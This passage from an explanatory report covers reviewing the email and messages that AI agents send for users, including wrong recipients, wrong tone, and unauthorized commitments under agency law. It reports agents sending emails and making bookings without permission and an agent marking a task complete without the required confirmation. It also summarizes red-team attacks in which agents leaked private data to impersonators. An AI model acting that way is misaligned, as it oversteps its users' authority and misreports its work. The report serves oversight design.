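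*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) measured this kind of leak in 100 scenarios using mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. In each scenario, one agent held private information about someone, and another tried to obtain it by sending messages. When GPT-4.1-mini sent the requests, GPT-4.1 leaked something in 19.2% of runs and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano in 42.4%. These leaks came from simple requests. Newer models may do better or worse.

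Zhang and Yang then used AI models to search alternately for better attacks and better defenses. They measured "leak velocity", which is 100% if an agent gives away everything in its first action and 0% if it gives away nothing. With GPT-4.1-mini as both attacker and defender, the average rose from 3.4% to 76.0% after the first search for attacks. An improved defense cut it to 2.5%, new attacks raised it to 42.2%, and a second round of defense reduced it to 7.1%. The successful attacks included impersonating someone and forging consent. The stronger defenses made the agent verify who was asking before it shared anything.

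Impersonation shows why Mary needs to check both the address and the text. If a stranger writes as "Rob" from a new address and asks for the price list, the agent's reply goes to the intended address but reaches the wrong person. A first-time-contact warning would help in that case, but it wouldn't have helped with Gaskell, because the reporter was the person the agent had chosen to email.

To help catch leaks to a genuine contact, the app could record which threads and files the agent read before writing the message. If a reply to one supplier draws on a thread with another, Mary has a reason to read the reply in full. This would produce some false alarms, since an agent may read a competitor's quote just to decide whether an offer is reasonable.

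### Which details reveal a wrong recipient

A person reviewing sent messages can check five details about a recipient quickly, provided the app displays them. Ma's and Mac's cases show how much each would have helped:

| Detail | Three lawyers on one email | Bank balances in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | Shows three people on one message, though each address may be correct | Slack has no email address to show; the channel's name and number of members would do the same job |
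| First-time contact | Flags any lawyer who was new, but would also flag three correct separate emails | Probably no flag, because the channel belonged to Mac's own company |
| Outside the organization | Flags the lawyers if they were outsiders, as they would be in separate emails | No flag if only colleagues could read the channel |
| Difference from the usual group | Flags the message if the three had never shared a thread | Flags the post if earlier audits went somewhere else |
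| Where the agent got the address | Might show that the three addresses came from separate conversations | Might show that the agent had matched a channel name by itself |

Showing the full address is most useful when the recipient's name is correct but the address is wrong. Mail programs often show only "Bob Smith", which hides whether the message went to his address at his current employer or his previous one. For a group address, the app should also show how many people receive the message.

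An "external" label would have been misleading in Mac's case because it implies that colleagues are safe recipients, when they may be the very people who shouldn't see a salary, a medical appointment or a bank balance. Personal information needs a narrower boundary, such as "only me". If a financial audit has previously gone only to Mac, the app should show a warning the first time it goes to anyone else, even someone he talks to every day.

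The most useful detail to show Mary about the email to the three lawyers is that they had never been on a thread together. The app could show this in one line: "3 recipients at 3 firms. They have never shared a thread." Mary could understand that without opening the email, and a digest could list such messages near the top. If she found the email the next morning, a recall would probably fail with outside firms, so she would need to write to each lawyer separately.

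Showing where the agent found an address can help when two people have similar names, but the label "from Contacts" doesn't help Mary much if both Bobs are in her contacts. It would help more to show her request, the agent's choice and the other Bob together: "You asked for 'Bob'. Sent to Bob Jones at Northside Supplies. You also have Bob Smith at Harbor Legal." She could then see at once whether the agent chose the Bob she meant.

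## Messages sent in the wrong tone

Tone is the attitude a recipient reads from a message, such as friendliness, impatience or contempt. It depends on the words, who is writing to whom, and what has just happened between them. "Could you send the invoice today?" is an ordinary request from a customer, but it would seem callous if the supplier had written that morning that her father had died.

The sender's rank also affects how a message is read. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Missed Signals* (2006) describes a psychologist named Kenny who emailed his staff that he would "really like" them to attend an event. They took it as a command. An agent that learned the same phrase from a senior employee's messages to her friends could alarm a junior colleague by using it.

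An agent can get the tone wrong in at least four ways. Suppose a supplier named Tom Reed, whom Mary has known for ten years, delivers a week late and then goes into the hospital:

| Fault | What the agent writes | How Tom may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | "This delay is unacceptable." | Mary is ending a friendly relationship over one mistake |
| Too warm | "No problem at all, these things happen!" | Mary doesn't mind late deliveries |
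| Unlike the user | "Dear Mr. Reed, I trust this message finds you well." | Mary is angry, or someone has broken into her account |
| Fit for a person but offensive from a machine | "I was so sorry to hear about your surgery." | Kind, until he learns that Mary never saw it |

A stranger reading these four lines would probably object only to the first. To see what is wrong with the other three, a reviewer needs to know how Mary feels about the delay, how she usually writes to Tom, and whether she asked for the message.

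### How writers misjudge their own tone

Even people who write their own email often misjudge how it will sound. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on this. In one, students worked in pairs. One student sent the other serious and sarcastic statements on everyday topics such as food and the weather, and the partner had to tell which were which. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

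Senders expected their partners to judge the tone of about 78% of the statements correctly, whether by email or voice recording. Partners who heard the recordings got 73% right. Those who read the emails got 56% right, little better than guessing, but believed they had understood about 90%.

Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A writer who means a line as a joke "hears" it as a joke while typing, and forgets that the reader has only the words. The 56% figure probably doesn't apply to business email, because sarcasm is unusually hard to convey in writing and these statements came with no earlier conversation. But the experiment shows that neither the sender's confidence nor the reader's is good evidence that a message came across as intended.

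People may misjudge messages to friends even more than messages to strangers. In *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010), people who tried to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Mary might therefore skim her agent's messages to friends, assuming they will know what she meant.

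### Does a reviewer make the same mistake?

These experiments tested messages that people had written themselves, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to a user reviewing an agent's messages. There is reason to expect the user to judge tone better. Mary didn't write the agent's email, so she has no intended tone in mind and reads it much as Tom will.

If Mary told the agent to send "a friendly reminder", she is likely to read the result as friendly. If the app shows her the message before her instruction, she may be more likely to notice how it sounds to Tom, who never saw the instruction. She can also try reading a doubtful sentence aloud in an irritated voice. If it sounds natural that way, Tom may hear irritation too.

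An agent can also misread the tone of the user's instruction. When Mary types "Great, thank him for the wonderful service", the agent has to decide from the text alone whether she is pleased or furious. If it guesses wrong, even a well-written email can express the opposite of what she feels.

### The dispute with Lemonade

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, may have sent an email in the wrong tone to a user's insurer. The user, Hormold, wrote on OpenClaw's *Shoutouts* page that the agent had "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance" because it misinterpreted Hormold's response. After the agent's email, the insurer began to reinvestigate the case instead of rejecting it immediately, and Hormold thanked the AI in the post.

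The post doesn't include the email or the response that the agent misread. The email may have been rude, or it may have been a polite objection that Hormold never meant to make, in which case the fault would lie in what it said rather than its tone. Li, an actuary, describes the incident in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* as an agent escalating a dispute. Li relies on a company's blog post for this account and notes that reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward.

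Hormold seems to have benefited from the mistake, but that is little evidence that the tone was right. An insurer may reopen a claim because a customer is angry, but a small supplier who got the same email might stop answering. To judge the message, Hormold would need to see the original response and the agent's email side by side.

Repetition can also make a harmless message offensive. On OpenClaw's *What People Are Building* page, another user reported that the agent had sent thousands of messages in a loop to someone who had contacted the user on WhatsApp. Even if every message was polite, the recipient would have had good reason to feel harassed. A user who opened only one of them would miss the problem unless the app also showed how many the agent had sent.

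### Can an agent write like its user?

Some users want their agents to sound like them. On the same OpenClaw page, one user says his agents draft social media posts "in my voice", and another has his agent impersonate him in a group chat with friends, which he calls hilarious. These posts show that people enjoy the feature, but they aren't evidence that the imitation would fool anyone.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, tested imitation more systematically. They gave language models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 real authors, had the models write in each author's style, and scored the results with several measures, including software that tries to identify a text's author. The models came fairly close in structured formats such as news and email, but struggled with the informal writing on blogs and forums. Newer models may do better, but if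 the pattern holds, an agent might imitate Mary's emails to suppliers well and her texts to her sister badly.

Mary also writes differently to different people. If an agent learns her style from all her sent mail together, it may write in an average tone that is too stiff for Tom and too casual for her bank. Her past messages to the same person are a better guide.

Even a good imitation may not satisfy the user. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, writes that he lets several agents sort his inbox but always turns down the replies they draft, though he doesn't think the drafts are bad. He wants to know what the agents are telling people in his name and what he is "signing up for", and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

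### How recipients judge messages written with AI

Recipients don't always dislike AI writing. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon showed 887 working adults three types of messages generated by either ChatGPT or Google's AI, and told only some of them that AI had been used. Participants generally viewed the messages favorably, regardless of the message type, the AI tool, or whether they were told about it.

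The same researchers got a less favorable result when they also asked about the sender. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that they surveyed 1,100 professionals and found that people's views of a message conflicted with their views of its sender. Participants read congratulatory messages written with different amounts of AI help, from light grammar edits to mostly AI-written text. Asianet Newsable's *Study shows using AI in workplace emails can damage trust* reports that the AI-assisted writing often scored well for clarity and polish. However, only 40–52% of participants considered a supervisor sincere after heavy use of AI, compared with 83% after light use. An agent that writes and sends the whole message does more of the work than AI did even in the study's heaviest-use case.

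In CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails*, participants rated their own use of AI about the same whether the help was light or heavy, but were more skeptical of supervisors who used more of it. This is a further reason to doubt Mary's judgment of her agent's messages. She may see a congratulatory note as hers because she approved of the idea, while the employee who receives it sees that she didn't bother to write it.

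Ratings of sample messages may exaggerate the effect, because the study drew attention to the use of AI. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) instead studied pairs of people texting each other with "smart replies", short AI suggestions that a person can send with a tap. The suggestions sped up the conversations and made the language more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies rated that partner lower.

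*Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. People seem to object less to AI itself than to the impression that someone has outsourced a personal effort. If that is right, an agent can confirm a meeting without offending anyone, but it risks offending people when it congratulates, apologizes or consoles. Mary also can't count on recipients not knowing that an agent wrote the message, because disclosure rules may require the agent to identify itself.

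If a message offends someone, Mary may be tempted to blame the agent. The review describes an experiment in which people whose conversations went badly tended to hold the AI responsible, so the excuse may work. But blaming the agent also shows the recipient that she hadn't read the message sent in her name. An apology written by the agent would make matters worse.

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

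On December 25, 2025, an AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and sent an email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, thanking him for more than four decades of work in computing. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal. Willison (2025) published the email, Pike's response and the agent's log in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*.

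The email was polite. It praised Pike's software and books and closed "With sincere appreciation". The agent sent it from its own address, under the model's name, with a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Pike replied in a public post full of obscenities, saying he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He was furious at the AI industry for its waste and its effect on society, and at its machines for thanking him for "striving for simpler software".

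The same letter from a young programmer might have pleased him. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, objected to a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Thanks AI!*, he mocked it as an attempt to express "an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever". A tone detector that scores only the words would flag neither email, because both are warmly worded.

The agents' goal that week was to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organizers told them that an act counted only if they got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The agent that wrote to Pike marked its task complete with no evidence of how Pike felt about the email. It had confirmed only that the email was sent, by seeing Gmail's confirmation and watching the number of messages in its Sent folder rise from 58 to 59.

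Other recipients objected, according to the AI-written summary on the same page, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people wasn't a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." But the owner of a chair-caning business sent a friendly answer. Recipients evidently react differently, which makes it hard to predict when a message's tone will be wrong.

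A human reviewer might not have caught it either. In a response quoted by Willison, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, said people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The team then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. A rule like that deals with the problem better than checking the wording does. Mary could similarly forbid her agent to send thanks, condolences, congratulations or apologies unless she has asked for that particular message.

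### What a display can show

For the remaining messages, the app can help Mary judge the tone without reading every word. The simplest way is to show her the opening and closing lines exactly as the agent sent them, because greetings and sign-offs reveal a lot about the writer's attitude. Reading 20 words from each of 100 messages would take her just over eight minutes, instead of more than an hour for the full texts.

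Quoting only the opening and closing of an email misses anything unpleasant in the middle. An email that opens with "Hi Tom" and ends with "Thanks, Mary" can still contain "As I have now explained twice". The app could also quote any sentence that refuses, complains, apologizes or comments on the recipient's behavior.

A second method is to show the agent's message beside the last one Mary wrote to the same person herself. She doesn't have to describe her own style to notice that she would never call Tom "Mr. Reed". For a new contact, the app could show a message she wrote to someone in a similar role, though this comparison works less well. An old message can also mislead her if the relationship has changed since she wrote it.

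The app can automatically look for messages that differ from how the user normally writes. It might track how Mary greets each person, how long her messages are and how often she uses exclamation points, then show a line such as "You usually start with 'Hi Tom' and write about 30 words. This message started with 'Dear Mr. Reed' and had 140 words."

Checking many habits at once produces many false alarms. Suppose the app checks ten, and Mary's own messages break each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary message breaks at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the app flags only messages that break two or more, the figure drops to about 9%. Real habits aren't independent, since a formal letter tends to be both longer and stiffer, but the calculation shows why the app shouldn't flag every small difference.

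An agent that matches Mary's usual style can still get the tone wrong. A formal complaint shouldn't sound like her usual notes to Tom, and if Tom has just lost his father, a cheerful message in her normal style would pass every check and still be badly wrong. The app should therefore show Mary the recipient's last message. It should also state whether she asked for the agent's message, whether the recipient had ever written to her, and how many messages the agent has sent them that day.

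### Why a tone label or summary can hide the fault

An app could save even more of Mary's time by labeling each message "friendly" or "firm", or by summarizing it in a line. Both can remove the evidence she needs. A label based on the words leaves out the relationship and the moment. A summary restates what the message said in the summarizer's own, usually neutral, voice, so a harsh email and a gentle one about the same delay can produce the same line. Here is how some of the messages above might appear:

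| Message | Plausible label | Plausible summary | What Mary wouldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email to Pike | Warm | "Thanked Rob Pike for his work" | A machine claimed to feel grateful to a stranger |
| Kenny's invitation | Friendly | "Invited staff to the event" | The staff would take it as an order |
| "Dear Mr. Reed" | Professional | "Asked Tom about the late delivery" | Mary has called him Tom for ten years |
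| "As I have now explained twice" | Neutral | "Explained the returns process" | The sentence sounds impatient |

When a message has the wrong tone, labeling it "friendly" is worse than giving it no label, because the user is less likely to open it. If the model that wrote the message also labels it, it may repeat its mistake. For example, a model that mistook the user's sarcasm for gratitude and wrote a thank-you note would label the note "appreciative" without flagging a problem.

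Tone labels are safer when they can only increase the scrutiny a message gets. The app could move a message up the list if it detects anger, but not move one down for seeming friendly. A summary can still tell the user what the message was about, as long as the agent's exact words appear beside it.

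## Messages and commitments the user did not authorize

A message can reach the right person in the right tone and still do something the user never agreed to. An unauthorized message is one that nobody asked the agent to send, such as an email to a supplier when Mary only asked the agent to look up the supplier's prices. An unauthorized commitment appears inside a message the user did request. For example, Mary asks the agent to thank the supplier for a quote, and it also accepts the quote.

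A user can often spot an unauthorized message without opening it, because she doesn't remember asking for it. She is more likely to miss an unauthorized commitment, because it appears in a message she expected to find.

Agents can also commit their users through booking forms. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts a Forbes report about investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

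### The reports about Instinct and ChatGPT

Instinct is an invite-only assistant from Spear Street Technology. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that it had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first" the night before. She disconnected her email and told the assistant it had broken her trust. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy software, reproduces her statement.

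Stanton's account is first-hand, but it doesn't include the email's text, its recipient or the instructions the agent was following. The agent may have ignored a limit or read an earlier request too broadly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), Spear Street later said it took the testers' security concerns seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions. The company neither confirmed nor denied Stanton's account in that reply.

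Whether the email did any harm depends on what counts as harm. The database lists it as an incident. But *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the reports about Instinct as a hazard because nobody had documented actual harm. Stanton's complaint was about trust. She wrote that a single unauthorized action could reset it to zero.

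The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker. On September 20, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. The claim spread when Katie Miller posted screenshots on X of a Reddit discussion, drawing more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) noted that no independent evidence confirms that ChatGPT sent the email.

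The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done and promising to stop. Even if they are genuine, this proves little, because a model can apologize for an email that doesn't exist, just as it can report success after a failure. Better evidence would be the copy in the Sent folder and the app's log of the send call. The log might also show whether the user had turned off approval prompts or had clicked "Allow" without reading the email. In either case, the user would have permitted ChatGPT to send the email, though perhaps without wanting this message sent.

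Stanton found her email quickly, but many other faults take longer to discover. Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold that lists 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to discover, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

### What the user permitted and what the recipient could believe

Under US agency law, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to do so. An instruction to "accept $4.80 a unit" gives the agent actual authority to accept that price. An instruction to "sort things out with the supplier" might cover agreeing to a new delivery date, but it is a poor basis for accepting a price increase.

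A product's terms of service can complicate the question of whether a user authorized a commitment. According to Captain Compliance, Instinct's terms let the agent enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user. The company could therefore argue that Yeh had authorized the booking. Yeh would answer that asking the agent to find a table doesn't authorize it to reserve one, and that no reasonable assistant would read a general clause from sign-up as overriding his request. The clause might still help the company in a dispute over who pays the fee.

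The supplier can't see any of these instructions, so the law also protects the supplier's reasonable beliefs. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes it may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. If Mary's agent writes "I am authorized to agree prices", that sentence alone isn't enough, because it comes from the agent. If Mary has told the supplier to settle orders with her agent, or has honored its last ten agreements, the supplier has a much better case. A private instruction never to pay more than $4.50 wouldn't help her against a supplier who couldn't have known about it.

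Ending an agent's actual authority doesn't end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. If Mary's agent has been settling orders under its own address, she should tell her regular suppliers when she disconnects it.

These rules assume that the supplier knows an agent is involved, but often the supplier sees only Mary's name and believes she wrote the email herself. The Restatement's section on estoppel, a rule that stops people from denying what they have led others to believe, comes closer to this situation. It applies when a person never presented anyone as her agent, but someone else reasonably relies on a transaction that appears to be hers and suffers a loss. She is liable if she intentionally or carelessly caused the belief that the transaction was hers, or if she knew about that belief and its likely effect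 but took no reasonable steps to correct it. Because of the second condition, reading a sent message can put Mary in a worse position unless she then writes to the supplier.

### When the agent is software

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which both sides consent, and it treats a program as a tool, so a program isn't legally an agent. Courts have to either apply the rules above by analogy or treat the email as Mary's own act. The second approach may be worse for her, because she can't argue that a tool exceeded its authority.

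The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, comes close to the second approach. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The official comments say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, but they leave courts room to adapt if programs come to act autonomously.

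UETA doesn't make every automated email binding. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Whether an email's words amount to an offer or an acceptance depends on ordinary contract law.

Section 10 of the Act gives some relief for mistakes, mainly to the person dealing with someone else's agent. If the supplier mistypes a quantity while dealing with Mary's agent, and the agent gives no chance to correct it, the supplier can avoid the effect of the error by notifying her promptly and returning anything received. Mary has no matching right when her own agent gets the price wrong. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps most when the other side should have noticed the error. For example, a supplier who quoted $4.80 and received an acceptance at $48 would have trouble claiming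 to have believed that Mary meant to pay $48.

In Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt directly with a company's responsibility for automated statements in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund.

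Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
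3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

The tribunal calculated that Moffatt would have paid C$979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

A supplier could use similar reasoning against Mary, because her agent's email comes from her account just as the chatbot's answer came from the airline's website. Linking to the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada from liability, so a general disclaimer in an email footer might not protect Mary. But the tribunal based the duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and Mary may have no such relationship with a supplier. The tribunal also didn't decide whether the chatbot had authority to make a contract.

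The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, but treats it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In a commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "rather superficially".

Since then, as Vogel notes, California has stopped companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The statute, in force since January 2026, covers defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, so it could also apply to a user such as Mary. Defendants can still raise other defenses, such as arguing that the email caused no loss. Vogel thinks nobody has settled what authorization means when software acts, and the disputes she describes support her. In October 2026, for example, financial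 institutions reported personal agents operating inside customers' accounts, and one agent had called a bank without authorization to file a complaint.

### A definition and a repair procedure from government purchasing

In US government purchasing, the long-standing text of section 1.602-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) defines an unauthorized commitment as an agreement that isn't binding solely because the government representative who made it lacked the authority to do so. For example, an engineer makes an unauthorized commitment by telling a contractor to start work before a contracting officer has approved the purchase.

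The government can repair the problem by ratification, which means accepting afterwards an act that nobody had authorized at the time. An official may ratify the agreement only under these conditions:

- The government has received and accepted the goods or services, or will otherwise benefit.
- The official has the power to make such a commitment.
- The contract would have been proper if an authorized officer had made it.
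- A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable and recommends payment, normally with a lawyer's agreement.
- The money is available now and was available when the representative made the commitment.
- The approval complies with the agency's own limits.

Most of this works for an individual. When Mary finds that her agent has ordered 500 brackets, she can consider whether she needs them, whether the price is fair, whether she can pay, and whether she would have agreed if asked. If the answers are yes, she should approve the order explicitly and save a note of her decision, so that nobody has to guess later what her silence meant.

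The definition itself applies less well to private users. Apparent authority generally doesn't bind the US government, so a contractor who relies on an official without actual authority bears the risk. Private users don't have this protection. Mary's agent can bind her to a commitment she never authorized, and she then has to negotiate with the supplier.

### Can a digest bind the user?

A digest might change the user's legal position as well as inform her. The argument that it does has three premises:

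1. A user ratifies an unauthorized commitment if she knows the material facts and consents to it.
2. A digest that reports the commitment gives her that knowledge.
3. Her silence after receiving the digest counts as consent.

If all three hold, a user who receives a digest and does nothing has accepted every commitment in it.

Agency law supports the first premise. The American Law Institute's Restatement defines ratification as affirming another's earlier act so that it takes effect as if done with actual authority. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all material facts and that her consent must refer to specific conduct. But ratification may not apply to software. In a case about an advertising text message, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company couldn't ratify an act by someone who was neither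 its agent nor claiming to be. If a program can't be an agent, Mary arguably has nothing to ratify. A court might still apply the rule by analogy, or skip it and treat the email as hers.

The second premise is wrong because a person can be sent information without knowing it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, with full knowledge of all relevant events. An email in Mary's inbox lets her learn what the agent did, but she hasn't made any decision about the act until she reads the email.

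According to DeMott, a principal doesn't consent to an unauthorized act merely by staying silent after learning of it, even if she knows all the facts. But DeMott says a court can infer consent if past dealings give the principal reason to know the third party will take her silence as agreement, or if she keeps the benefit of the deal. If Mary has always let the supplier's orders go ahead unless she objected within two days, a court could infer consent from her silence on the third day. It could also infer consent if she unpacked the brackets and used them.

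Courts can be cautious about finding ratification even when the principal has accepted money. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the payment. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The appeals court declined to treat this as clear ratification without more facts, because nothing the client signed indicated that accepting the money would approve the settlement. By the same reasoning, clicking a button marked "Done" at the bottom of a digest is weak evidence that Mary approved any particular promise in it, while clicking one marked "Accept $4.80 a unit" would be much stronger evidence that she approved that price.

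Suppose the agent accepts $4.80 on Monday, the digest arrives on Tuesday with the price in it, and Mary doesn't open it. The argument fails at its second premise, because she doesn't know about the acceptance and hasn't decided anything. The supplier's best reply is that she chose not to know. According to *Authorization By Ratification*, an old textbook chapter from Chest of Books, the principal must be fully informed but may not remain willfully ignorant. Under the Restatement's commentary, a court may similarly hold a principal to a ratification if she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and went ahead without investigating. Missing one digest hardly meets that standard. It would be different if the subject line had read "Your agent accepted a price increase" and Mary had archived the email, then paid the first invoice.

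Leaving digests unread is still a bad way to avoid commitments, because the supplier can argue apparent authority or carelessness without proving that Mary read anything.

Suppose Mary reads the digest, which contains the line "Agreed terms with Northside for 500 brackets", and replies "Good". She has consented without knowing the price, which is plainly a material fact. Page explains in *The Law Of Contracts*, an old treatise, that a principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts may avoid both the ratification and the original contract, at least against people who haven't acted on the ratification in good faith. If the supplier has cut the steel because Mary wrote back to confirm, she may no longer be able to avoid the contract.

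An obvious gap in the digest may also be worse for Mary than a hidden error. Under the Restatement, a principal's lack of knowledge protects her if she was unaware of it. If the digest wrongly gave the price as $4.20, Mary would have no reason to look further. If it mentioned only "terms", a supplier could argue that she knew the order had a price and took the risk of approving it without checking.

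A principal's silence can change the agent's authority for future acts even when it doesn't ratify past ones. DeMott notes that when a principal has known about similar acts and not objected, this helps to show what the agent could reasonably believe she wanted. If Mary reads about three small price increases in her digests and doesn't object, a court could find that her agent had actual authority for the fourth. The supplier may also rely on the pattern.

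Waiting may also be unfair to the third party. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can see how the market moves before she decides, while the third party believes it already has a deal. If Mary suspects that an acceptance was unauthorized, she should promptly approve it or object, rather than wait to see whether steel gets cheaper.

### How software finds commitments

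A digest can report a price or a promise only if the app has found it in the message. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models could write email. *Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"* (Cohen, Carvalho and Mitchell, 2004) sorted messages by speech act rather than topic. A speech act is something a person does by saying it, such as promising or refusing. The paper described each act with a verb and a noun, such as "propose a meeting" or "commit to a task". People labeled a set of real emails, and a program learned from them which words went with which acts.

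For some categories, more than 80% of the messages the software flagged contained the act (its precision), and it flagged more than 50% of the messages that contained the act (its recall). Suppose 20 of Mary's 100 sent messages contain a commitment. At exactly 80% precision and 50% recall, the software would flag 10 of them, miss the other 10, and add two or three false alarms. That might be good enough for a to-do list, but it would be a poor way to find out what an agent has promised.

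Carvalho and Cohen (2006) improved the method in *Improving "Email Speech Acts" Analysis via N-gram Selection* by cleaning up the messages and training the software on short sequences of words, such as "I will", instead of single words. These changes cut errors by 26.4% on average compared with the 2004 study.

A reply can also commit the user to terms that appear only in the message it answers. If the supplier asks for $4.80 a unit and the agent answers "Works for us, go ahead", the reply accepts the whole offer without stating a price or using the usual wording of a promise. Software that checks only Mary's sent mail will probably miss this commitment.

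Detectors can also do badly on unfamiliar mail. *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* (Azarbonyad, Sim and White, 2019) found that software could extract commitments reliably when trained and tested on mail from the same collection, but did worse on mail from another. A detector trained on office email might therefore recognize "I'll send the report by Friday" but miss the commitment in a builder's text message, "ok 3 coats, same money".

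Current language models can read the whole thread together with the user's instructions, and they don't need thousands of labeled examples. The app could ask a model to quote every statement in the email that promises, accepts, offers or concedes something. Ordinary software can then check that each quote appears in the email, which catches commitments the model made up but not ones it missed.

The older accuracy figures don't show how well a current model would find commitments in messages, so a developer should measure it. If people marked 200 messages that contain commitments and the model found 190, its recall would be 95%, though with a sample that size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. The developer should count missed commitments about prices separately from those about lunch dates, because a model could reach 95% overall while missing many of the commitments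 that cost money.

Finding a commitment is also easier than deciding whether the user authorized it. "We accept $4.80" reads the same whether or not Mary agreed to the price, so the app has to compare the sentence with what she told the agent.

### Three statements in one email

Suppose Mary's supplier, Tom Reed, has asked for $4.80 a unit, and some of the brackets in his last delivery were damaged. She tells her agent: "Tell Tom we accept $4.80 for the 500 brackets, and ask him what happened to the damaged ones." Before it writes, the agent reads the thread and her calendar, which has an entry for Friday marked "Finish drawings?" It then sends this:

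> Hi Tom, we accept $4.80 a unit for the 500 brackets. You'll have our final drawings by Friday. I'm sorry about the damaged brackets, our warehouse stacked them badly. Thanks, Mary

The app can take each statement and look for an instruction that covers it:

| Statement | What it does | Closest match | Did Mary authorize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we accept $4.80 a unit for the 500 brackets" | Accepts an order worth $2,400 | Her instruction, with the same price and quantity | Yes |
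| "You'll have our final drawings by Friday" | Promises a deadline | The calendar entry | No; the entry shows a plan, and she never asked the agent to promise it |
| "our warehouse stacked them badly" | Admits fault | None | No; she had asked Tom what happened |

The price is the easiest to check because the app can compare numbers. It should also compare the quantity, since 5,000 brackets at "$4.80 a unit" would match her price but cost her $24,000.

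The deadline shows why the app has to separate instructions from information. A model asked to justify "Friday" could cite the calendar, but Mary put a question mark after that entry, and even a firm plan isn't a promise to Tom. He might book machine time for Monday and bill her for it if the drawings don't arrive. The app should therefore accept only her instructions, or rules she has approved, as authority for a commitment. Email from other people shouldn't count, or Tom could authorize a promise by asking for it.

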